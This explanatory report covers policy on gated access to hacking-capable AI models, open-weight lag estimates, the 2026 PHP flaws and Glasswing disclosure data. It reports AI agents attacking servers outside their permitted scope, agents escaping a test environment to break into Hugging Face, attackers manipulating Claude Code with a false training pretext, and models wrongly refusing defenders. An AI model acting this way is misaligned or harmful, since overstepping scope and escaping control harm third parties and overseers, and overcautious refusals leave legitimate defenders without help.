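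Checking users does not control what the model does. An AI agent with permission to test one server may attack another that its user never mentioned. OpenAI has encouraged members to use a mode in which an automatic reviewer examines risky actions before the agent takes them. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the agreed limits. ANI reports that in OpenAI's tests, the new model avoided attacking services outside its permitted scope 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Failures fell from about one in 18 tests to about one in 1,400, but an agent that runs thousands of tasks could still overstep several times.

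### Anthropic's smaller circle

Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit flaws alarmed security specialists, only to a tightly controlled group of partners through Project Glasswing. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, contrasted this with OpenAI's decision in April to open models with fewer safeguards to vetted American government agencies, from federal to local. Anthropic argued that a slower approach would restrain the arms race with hackers. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said protection should not be reserved for "the Fortune 50".

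Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, which, like Daybreak, gives approved defenders models with fewer safeguards. The companies therefore differ more in how many people can use their most capable model than in method. GPT-6 Cyber has narrowed that difference, because OpenAI also gave it to a small selected group first.

A smaller group is easier to protect. Suppose, as an invented example, that each member organisation has a 0.5% chance a year of losing control of its access. In a group of 50, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. In a group of 2,000, at least one loss is practically certain, and the developer would expect about ten a year. The harm depends on how quickly the developer notices and closes the account.

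However, a larger group protects more systems directly, though how much that matters depends on who the members are. If the 50 include the makers of the main browsers and operating systems, their repairs may protect more people than 2,000 organisations that each look after only their own network. A small group works worst where each organisation runs its own software, as a utility with custom control programs may, because nobody else will search that software for flaws.

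### When refusals stop defenders

A 2026 paper calls the wrongful blocking of defenders "defensive refusal bias". A defender's request often looks like an attacker's. In an example from OpenAI, a user asked for a program that demonstrates a published flaw in React, software for building websites. A defender needs such a program to check that it breaks the old version of React but fails against the patched one. OpenAI's ordinary model at the time, GPT-5.5, flagged the conversation as a possible security risk and suggested rephrasing the request or joining the access programme.

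Because attackers are rare among people who ask about exploits, even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 people asking are attackers, and that a filter stops 95% of attackers and 5% of everyone else. It stops nine or ten attackers and about 500 legitimate users. Vetting is meant to improve these odds by using evidence about the person, which a single message can't provide. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

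Refusals do the most damage during an attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fakti.bg's *Създаден е алианс за защита от изкуствен интелект* reports that leading American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, wrongly flagged the responders' analysis as malicious and refused to help. The responders switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on their own servers and used it to examine more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. An engineer at the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue access now solves the problem those responders faced.

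Giving dual-use tools only to checked users helps only the defenders who already have access. Over the weekend of 17 October, intruders broke into an older system belonging to OpenCode, which makes a popular AI programming tool. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity* describes how OpenCode successfully defended itself with leading AI models until their safety filters stopped them from helping. OpenCode had applied to OpenAI's programme for checked users before the attack, and by coincidence its approval arrived while the attack was still under way.

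### Emergency access for 72 hours

Two Yale law students, Dagher and Xiao, used the OpenCode case in that article to argue for an emergency line. An attack victim would call and get monitored access to models without guardrails for a limited time, perhaps 72 hours. They want the US government to help run the line because it often learns of an attack before the victim does. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has warned organisations more than 4,300 times since late 2022 that intruders were in their systems or about to be. CISA also already knows many possible callers, since nearly 7,800 operators of critical infrastructure use its free scanning service. The government already gives some users priority in telecommunications. Lying to a federal agency is also a crime, which should deter impostors.

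The plan would help most with organisations that have enrolled before an attack. A hotline that starts checking identities during an attack will either take too long or check too little. Hackers could also break into a company and call in its name, and a threat of prosecution means less to a gang in a country that won't extradite its members. Three days with an unguarded model could be enough to carry out a serious attack on somebody else.

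Limits on what callers can do with the model would reduce this danger. For example, the service could confine the model to the victim's own systems or have an agency expert approve any exploit. The agency could also call the victim back on a number it already holds. Much would still depend on the enrolment rules, because a small software company like OpenCode may not count as critical infrastructure.

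### When the wrong people get in

A chatbot user who claims to be a security tester may be lying. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's AI espionage disclosure* describes how, in 2025, attackers manipulated Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into targeting about 30 organisations. Anthropic identified the attackers as sponsored by the Chinese state. Thoughtworks likens the technique to telling the tool that an attack is part of a training course. Identity checks and proof of employment are harder to fake than a claim in a chat, although a state can set up a company that passes both.

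Stealing an approved user's access may be easier than posing as one. The OpenCode intruders took access keys, secret codes that let a program use a paid AI service and bill the key's owner. The keys let them use AI models through other people's accounts, while the same attack left OpenCode without help from such models. According to Playtech.ro's *Hackerii au atacat un instrument AI folosit de programatori*, the breach affected about 1.4% of the users of OpenCode's online console, and some of them were charged more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they thought the thieves might have.

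An API key also carries its owner's permissions, so in Daybreak, a thief who stole a key from a project with reduced refusals would get a less guarded model as well as free use. The approved list of network addresses directly counters this risk, but OpenAI describes it as a default requirement only for GPT-6 Cyber.

It is hard to know how often vetting fails. A company learns that it approved the wrong user only when it notices the misuse, and it has little reason to publicise the mistake, so a count of known cases would be too low.

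### Who should decide?

A vetted-access programme needs somebody to decide who counts as a defender. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather avoid that decision where possible. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, whose "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic. He argues that people live more freely where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that where attack is easy they have to choose between constant danger and a strong authority that protects them.

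He therefore favours tools that protect people without anybody's permission, such as clean indoor air, early detection of disease, and software whose security users can verify for themselves. A ventilation system that removes viruses protects everyone in the room. His 2025 essay, *d/acc*, kept this programme but conceded that it might not be enough if highly capable AI arrived within a few years. He suggested making the people who use, deploy and develop AI legally liable for harm. As a last resort, he proposed AI hardware that would stop working unless several international bodies renewed its authorisation every week. The authorisation would cover every machine or none, so the bodies could pause everybody but not favour one user over another. Daybreak, by contrast, is meant to distinguish between users.

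The main reply is that some capabilities, such as finding software flaws, cannot safely be released to everyone. ANI reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and work on other fixes was continuing. If the model had been free to download, anyone could have used it to build the same exploits before the fixes were finished. Sagan and Ostro objected to sharing asteroid deflection on similar grounds.

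The two positions are compatible for part of the problem, because the fix doesn't need the same restrictions as the tool that finds the flaw. For widely shared software, a small group can use the model to find flaws, and the software's maker can distribute one patch to all its users. This works less well for a company's own programs, since only the company can search and repair them, so it needs access to the model itself. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how it also lets approved security companies build its models into their products and services, so their customers benefit without applying one by one.

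Another objection is that, although somebody has to restrict these models, the companies selling them should not decide alone. They have commercial reasons to favour large customers, and a wrongly rejected applicant has little recourse. OpenAI's published rules require its approval even for customers who reach its models through Amazon's cloud service. A purchase does not guarantee approval, and an organisation that disputes OpenAI's decision about its eligibility has to raise it with OpenAI. Baker told Gold that the company did not think it should be the "sole determinants" of who gets its tools and would take some guidance from the White House. Government control would address the commercial objection but not Buterin's, since governments also hack and may judge applicants by their politics.

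Critics also say that delay harms defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Baker has said that attackers don't need the best models to do real damage, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). If mid-level models are enough for many attacks, restricting the best ones prevents fewer attacks but hinders defenders just as much. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, adds that companies with compliance contracts get the head start, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies use lack the budget for such contracts. Since September, OpenAI has offered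 maintainers subsidised access, which partly answers this complaint if they have time to apply and to use it.

These objections are strongest against limits on ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, where attackers already have adequate tools and refusals mostly hurt defenders. They are weaker against limits on GPT-6 Cyber, as long as open-weight models can't do the same things.

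In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still offered their most capable hacking models only to selected customers. OpenAI argued for access as wide as vetting allowed, while Anthropic favoured tighter control. OpenAI has joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which formed after the Hugging Face attack to develop defensive tools that organisations can download and run themselves. According to Fakti.bg, US regulators were pressing for limits on Chinese open-source models, and the alliance's leaders warned lawmakers that restricting open development would leave infrastructure exposed. If such limits had been in force in July, Hugging Face's responders might have had no model that would help them.

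Governments mostly took part as users. American agencies tested OpenAI's models at a workshop in Washington in April, and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO and several European cyber agencies among those the company has given access. The emergency line would change that role by having a public agency vouch for defenders the companies had not yet approved.

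## How long defenders keep a head start

Checking users keeps a dangerous capability away from attackers only until they can get it somewhere else. In AI, that usually happens when a developer releases an open-weight model that matches the restricted one. The policy researcher Toner calls the time before then an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

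### Why a costly capability becomes cheap

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why the head start exists and why it runs out. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper because each dollar buys more computation as chips improve, and because better algorithms need less computation for the same result. They cite estimates that AI chips double their computation per dollar about every two years, and that the computation needed for image recognition at a given standard halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. If both trends hold, the cost halves about every six and a half months.

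The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, close to the projected drop of about 160-fold over four years. There is less evidence for language models, but in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. GPT-3 had cost at least $4.6 million to train two years earlier. If costs fall about 160-fold every four years, a capability that costs $100 million to create would cost about $2 million three years later.

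Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same progress also has a performance effect, because a company that still spends $100 million gets a better model than before. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first and usually still have the strongest model when those capabilities spread. They can use it for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models do. This advantage shrinks when stronger models stop being more useful for a task, and it may not help where attack is much easier than defence. For instance, a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one.

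Toner argues that governments can watch the most advanced AI developers because few companies can afford the largest computing clusters. But keeping a given ability out of everyone's hands, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, gets harder every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent ban on spreading AI with such an ability would be both invasive and ineffective.

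She would rather use the buffer to prepare, and many of the preparations need no AI. Her examples include training for infrastructure operators, recovery plans, DNA order screening and stocks of protective equipment.

Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access to a capability, for instance by keeping new models private for a while, and by testing for dangers so that they learn of them sooner. Toner thinks the buffer for one biological danger had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known threats. A developer that tests too little loses part of the buffer, because some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after release.

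### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index of general ability that combines many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the lag at three months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face's responders later used, did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, including one with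 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers this comparison weaker because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

Estimates of the lag can differ even for a single model. DeepSeek judged that its open-weight V4 Pro trailed the best models by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. AISI found a five-month lag on its short hacking tasks, but in the 32-step attack V4 Pro did worse than a mid-range model seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a lag of about eight months on its own set of benchmarks.

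Part of the difference comes from whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models* measures, on 17 benchmarks, how long it takes an open-weight model to match a score first reached by a closed model. The lag is four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The likely reason is that developers of open-weight models train on the public questions, or on similar ones, which raises scores more than ability. Private tests may overstate the lag, because evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores.

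In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) give a lag of about eight months. They based it on past trends and made no new measurement, so it is best read as a summary of the longer estimates.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Several abilities, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
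| *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks, public and private | 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 (private) |
| Ee and Kraprayoon | Past trends | About 8 months |

These estimates all give the age of the closed model that a recent open-weight model matches, but defenders need to know when an open-weight model will match today's strongest closed model. Past lags can predict this only if progress is steady. It was not steady in April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen.

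In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the newest closed models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published the model's parameters. Counting from April, a lag of four to seven months would end between August and November 2026. Defenders do better to plan for four months, since an organisation that plans for eight and gets four will have half its work left to do.

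### Attackers who don't wait for an open release

A state that steals a model's parameters gets the same model the defenders have, with no lag and no safeguards. Pilz and colleagues also list competitors and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Distillation is a cheaper method, in which a developer asks a closed model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Ee and Kraprayoon consider it extremely difficult to stop. However, the copier can learn only from the answers the closed model gives, so a model that refuses to write exploits passes on less of that skill. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails on exploits.

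Other states can also develop their own strong models. Mint cites a Microsoft announcement from October 2026 that a Chinese state-linked group had used AI to attack hundreds of organisations.

The buffer can also shrink after a model's release. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, as happened on a small scale when researchers gave existing models supporting software. Nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

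The length of the head start therefore depends on the attacker. Defenders may have the full four to eight months against criminals who rely on free models, but very little time against a well-resourced state. Vetted access does more to limit the number of capable attackers than to keep the strongest ones out.

### How many systems remain exposed

Whether four months is long or short depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that every h months their owners fix half of the systems that are still vulnerable, and that attackers catch up after L months. The share still exposed at that moment is

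2^(−L/h)

| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months | Exposed after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% | under 1% |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 6% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 40% |

Exposure depends only on the ratio of the buffer L to the half-life for fixing, h. With a four-month buffer and a six-month half-life, exposure is 63%. Doubling the buffer to eight months or halving the half-life to three months lowers it to 40%. A longer buffer delays access for everyone who would benefit from the model, while faster fixing takes money and staff from the owners or whoever helps them.

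To cut exposure to 5% before the buffer ends, owners have to fix half of the remaining systems every four weeks if the buffer is four months, or every seven weeks if it is seven months. Lohn observes that organisations usually take much longer to install a patch than its maker took to write it, so a patch that took two months to write would take well over two months to install. This suggests that few owners fix systems that quickly.

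The formula also makes defenders look better off than they are, because it assumes that every owner works at the same speed. Suppose that half of the systems belong to well-staffed organisations with an h of one month and half to poorly staffed ones with an h of twelve. Owners would fix half of all systems in less than three months. But after seven months 34% would still be exposed, about twice the share expected from the early pace, and nearly all of them would belong to the poorly staffed group.

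### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of the world's websites, including those built with WordPress, use the programming language PHP. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) describes two flaws that could let an attacker without a password run programs on a website's server. In one, PHP runs out of memory while handling a request and later treats the unfinished data as valid. In the other, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing to memory it has already freed, which a later request can corrupt. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

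The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language, had known about the underlying problem since at least 2024. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug impacting wide swaths* (2026), the proposed fixes all had drawbacks, and the foundation blamed the delay on its security team's decision-making process and a lack of resources. At that point nobody had shown how to exploit the problem.

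On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's models at the foundation's request. On 11 August, a Calif researcher and OpenAI's own researchers each found a way to exploit the flaw. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found both flaws independently. The maintainers then worked on the repair in private for about two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine. Telling maintainers about a flaw privately and publishing it only after they have had time to fix it is called coordinated disclosure. OpenAI, Wiz and the internet company Cloudflare helped with testing and prepared protections, and OpenAI and its partners informed governments, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*.

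The maintainers planned to release the patches on 22 October but moved the release to the 21st because some details came out on the 20th. American and European agencies warned organisations the same day, and the US National Security Agency advised owners who couldn't update immediately to take their sites offline. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* quotes Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asking everyone "to take action tonight". Mint reports that Canada, the United Kingdom and at least seven other countries took government websites down as a precaution.

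Some sites were still offline on 23 October because their owners were waiting for a patch for their software or testing one. PHP 8.1 and older versions will get no official fix, so owners of sites that run them have to rely on a software supplier for a patch or move to a newer version. Press coverage in the first days reported how many governments had closed sites, not how many sites had installed the update, so it gives no value of h for PHP.

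Defenders seem to have had a brief head start, since the attack attempts that companies reported came after the disclosure. On 21 October the European Union's computer emergency team warned that example exploits were already circulating. Cloudflare soon recorded attempts to use the flaws, and its technology chief, Dane Knecht, said the company kept adjusting its protection as new methods appeared, according to Kiến Thức's *70% website toàn cầu đứng trước nguy cơ mất an ninh mạng*. These reports describe attempts and don't establish how many sites attackers took over.

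The two months of secrecy gave defenders time to finish a patch, but most owners could start installing it only when it was released, and by then attackers could read it too. Hackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, so for a published flaw L is a matter of days. If attacks begin two days after release and owners fix half of the remaining sites every week, 82% are still exposed when the attacks start. Even if owners fix half of the remaining sites every day, 25% are still exposed.

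Cloudflare narrowed this gap by switching on a filter that blocks known attacks for all customers of its web firewall, including those on the free plan, according to The Geek's *ИИ нашёл критические уязвимости в PHP*. Site owners didn't have to do anything. PHP's developers stress that such filters don't replace the update.

Telling more organisations before the release would also help, but a leak becomes more likely as the group grows, as with vetted access. OpenAI has proposed a five-stage procedure that would include early notice to affected organisations and help with installation after the release, according to IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站*.

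Tom's Hardware objects that the flaws might never have been exploitable without AI, so the researchers turned a harmless bug into a dangerous one. Wiz found the same flaws independently, which counts against this, since others could have found them too. But Wiz also used leading closed models, and Calif needed an unreleased OpenAI model to exploit the flaws. An attacker with only an open-weight model might have taken months longer. The case for searching early is that somebody would probably have found the flaws once models as capable as those Wiz and Calif used became common, and PHP would then have had no patch ready.

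### What the waiting costs

Restricting a model delays its misuse as well as its benefits, which Ee and Kraprayoon say could include life-saving innovations. It also separates organisations that have the best AI from those that don't. Each further month of delay adds less protection than the one before. With h at six months, the fifth month lowers exposure from 63% to 56%, but the twenty-fifth lowers it by less than one percentage point, while legitimate users still go without the model. If nobody uses the delay to fix anything, it only postpones the harm.

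Restriction also makes a developer's claims hard to check. Ee and Kraprayoon note that outsiders without access to Anthropic's Mythos can't easily verify whether it is "game-changing". A company may also benefit if people think its product is too dangerous to release. AISI, a government body, partly addressed this problem by measuring the jump in hacking ability itself. But the public still has to trust AISI's results, and AISI can't test every claim a company might make.

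Quiet months can also make people feel safer than they are. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this danger to China's "zero Covid" policy. After the first lockdowns, China suppressed the virus within its borders, and people could travel freely inside the country for two years. But its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them, so a devastating wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. China hadn't used the time the lockdowns gave it to protect the people most at risk. An organisation that has seen no AI-driven attacks during the buffer may likewise conclude that it needs no new defences.

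Even a well-used buffer may be too short. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. The same people would have to deal with all of them at once. A team that could fix half of the remaining systems every two months might need six months to do so if it divided its time among three threats. After four months, 63% of the systems would then still be exposed to each threat, instead of 25%.

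## From finding a flaw to fixing it: the evidence from Project Glasswing

PHP's maintainers needed about two months to repair two flaws, even with help from OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare. Maintainers of other open-source programs face much longer lists of flaws. Anthropic's models have been finding about 90 suspected flaws a day in such programs, and since May 2026 the company has published running totals of how many of these flaws people have checked, reported and repaired.

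The totals come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its Mythos Preview model. Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, announced the project for the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. The project started on 7 April with eleven organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free model use and gave $4 million to groups that help open-source maintainers.

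By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its published totals cover only this open-source work, so they can't be used to measure what the partners achieved.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

wolfSSL is a library of encryption code that runs on billions of devices. Among other things, it checks certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL that let an attacker forge certificates, so that a fake bank website would have looked genuine.

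Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit for it. In a typical search, supporting software maps the program, assigns several copies of the model to different parts, and collects the suspected flaws they report. This stage is now the fastest, and computing power limits its speed.

A person then has to check whether the suspected flaw is real. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do most of this checking. Their researchers reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. Few people have the skills for this work, and each case takes careful effort.

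The next step is coordinated disclosure, as with the PHP flaws. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline gives the maintainer a reason to act promptly, which matters because an attacker might find the same flaw while it stays secret. But publishing an unrepaired flaw also tells attackers about it. The finder can send reports only as fast as a project can handle them.

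The maintainer decides whether the flaw matters in the way people use the program, writes a patch, checks that it breaks nothing else and releases it. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Volunteers maintain many of these programs and have to fit the work around their jobs.

wolfSSL's developers have released a patch, but users don't get it directly. The library runs inside other companies' products, so each manufacturer has to build the new version into an update and each owner has to install it. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports on a survey by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Of the IT service providers surveyed, 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Their customers stay exposed while they wait.

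CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites Google's estimate that, on average, attackers exploit a new flaw seven days before a patch exists. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited. Installing a patch quickly limits the damage from these flaws, but defenders could have prevented the earliest attacks only by finding the flaws first.

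### Where the findings pile up

Anthropic's totals make it possible to compare the speed of each stage except installation. The table covers flaws of every severity. The last column shows the average monthly increase over the 5.4 months between the two dates.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected by a model | 23,019 | 37,966 | 2,800 |
| Checked by a person | 1,900 | 6,376 | 830 |
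| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 790 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 650 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 100 |

The November figures come from Anthropic (2026). For May, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* gives the numbers of flaws checked and confirmed, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the numbers reported and patched.

Models found suspected flaws more than three times as fast as people checked them. At the recent pace, checking the unreviewed findings would take about three years, even if the models found nothing more. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that just sending the findings to maintainers would take 2.4 years.

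Anthropic avoids part of this queue by sending some findings to maintainers without the outside check, often because the maintainers have asked for everything at once. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone out this way. The other 1,862 had passed the check, although the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings. Duplicates and flaws that maintainers already knew about explain some of the difference, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws have not reached maintainers because it lacks the capacity to report them.

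Patching is the slowest stage. The number of Anthropic-reported flaws that maintainers patched stayed at about 100 a month from May to November, although the number of reports more than tripled.

In May Anthropic said the checkers had looked at 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

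Anthropic offered three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days, some maintainers had patched flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded.

The 90-day window explained much of the shortfall in May, but it can't explain the November figures. By late August, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, only 39% of them would have had a patch in November. Unannounced fixes and duplicate reports would raise that share somewhat. Overloaded maintainers are the most likely explanation for the rest of the shortfall.

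### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the project since April. VulnCheck sells data that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, so it gains when people doubt that every flaw AI finds is urgent. But its figures come from public records that others can check, and Garrity agrees that AI is valuable for finding flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is based mainly on Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each flaw Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry shows little more than a hash of the flaw's details. Once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the details haven't changed.

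On 2 November the ledger held 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the 37,966 suspected flaws. Of these entries, 4,866 were reported flaws with no recorded fix, 193 were flaws Anthropic had yet to report, 217 were fixed, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Garrity pointed out that the number fixed had risen by only 15 since September, while Anthropic's models had found almost 12,000 more suspected flaws.

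The increase of 15 badly understates the repair work. Over the same two months, Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Entries in the ledger identify the affected program only after the disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch, so many repaired flaws probably still appear as unfixed. Garrity also counted 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in CVE records, the public catalogue of known flaws. That is twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger, and maintainers normally publish a CVE record once they have a fix.

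There are also reasons to doubt the quality of Anthropic's records. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the company's lists of CVE records disagreed, with 70 in one and 82 in another, and wondered whether anybody was reviewing them properly.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If outsiders already knew of a flaw, Anthropic withdraws the entry instead. VulnCheck treated the sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but the 1,654 duplicates are little evidence of that. They do show that Anthropic sent some maintainers the same flaw more than once, which took up their time.

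Garrity has better evidence for his concern about delay. In September he found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws listed in the ledger before Anthropic reported them.

He also questioned how the share of Anthropic's findings counted as real could have risen to 94.2% while duplicates piled up. The definition explains this too, because Anthropic counts a finding as real if a checker reproduces it, even if it duplicates another or the maintainer decides not to fix it. The rate is good evidence that the model rarely invents faults, but poor evidence of how many reports lead to useful repairs.

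Garrity's case is stronger on severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would therefore treat many ordinary bugs as emergencies.

He reports that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. One is in Ghost, a publishing platform, and lets a stranger read a site's whole database without logging in. The low count could mean that the flaws were unimportant, that maintainers repaired them in time, as the project intends, or that attackers had not yet tried to use them. Telling these apart would require knowing how often attackers exploited similar flaws that other people reported at the same time. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws that AI discovers let an attacker run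 programs on the victim's machine, so many of them would be useful to attackers.

Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic to comment on the criticism and had received no reply when it published.

### Owners who repair their own code

Repairs went much faster when organisations searched their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an older Claude model had found 22 flaws, 14 of them high-severity, in two weeks during an earlier collaboration.

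Anthropic's business customers used a tool called Claude Security to find and fix flaws in their own programs. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* explains that the tool traces how data moves through the code, describes each suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and drafts instructions for a patch. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. In seven months, open-source maintainers patched fewer than a third as many of the flaws Anthropic had found in their code.

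Anthropic attributes this difference mostly to ownership. A company's programmers can change their own code immediately, while an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer who first has to receive and understand a stranger's report. The company also knows which faults matter for its own use of the program, and it pays people to fix them. If the company runs the program on its own servers, it can install the patch the same day.

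The two totals are not directly comparable, however. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the customers found and left unrepaired, so nobody can calculate their repair rate. The customers also chose to run the tool, presumably because they had staff ready to act on the results, whereas Glasswing sent reports to maintainers whether or not they had time to deal with them.

A report about somebody else's software can still lead to a quick repair. CERT Polska, Poland's cyber emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software from the router maker MikroTik. OpenAI reports that the team tested the flaws on real routers and that MikroTik released fixes, which stopped the attacks the team had observed. In that case, the reports were well tested and went to a company with paid staff.

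### Maintainers' time and the deadline

Open-source projects differ greatly in how many reports they can handle. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and 4,458 of those flaws had no recorded patch, an average of between six and seven per project. At two weeks per fix, a project fixing that many one at a time would need about three months, if it received no new reports.

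Others do send maintainers more reports. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that AI speeds up attacks, reports and fixes, and that people also expect more of maintainers. Many of the early AI reports were worthless, but maintainers still had to read them. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they had no capacity left, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

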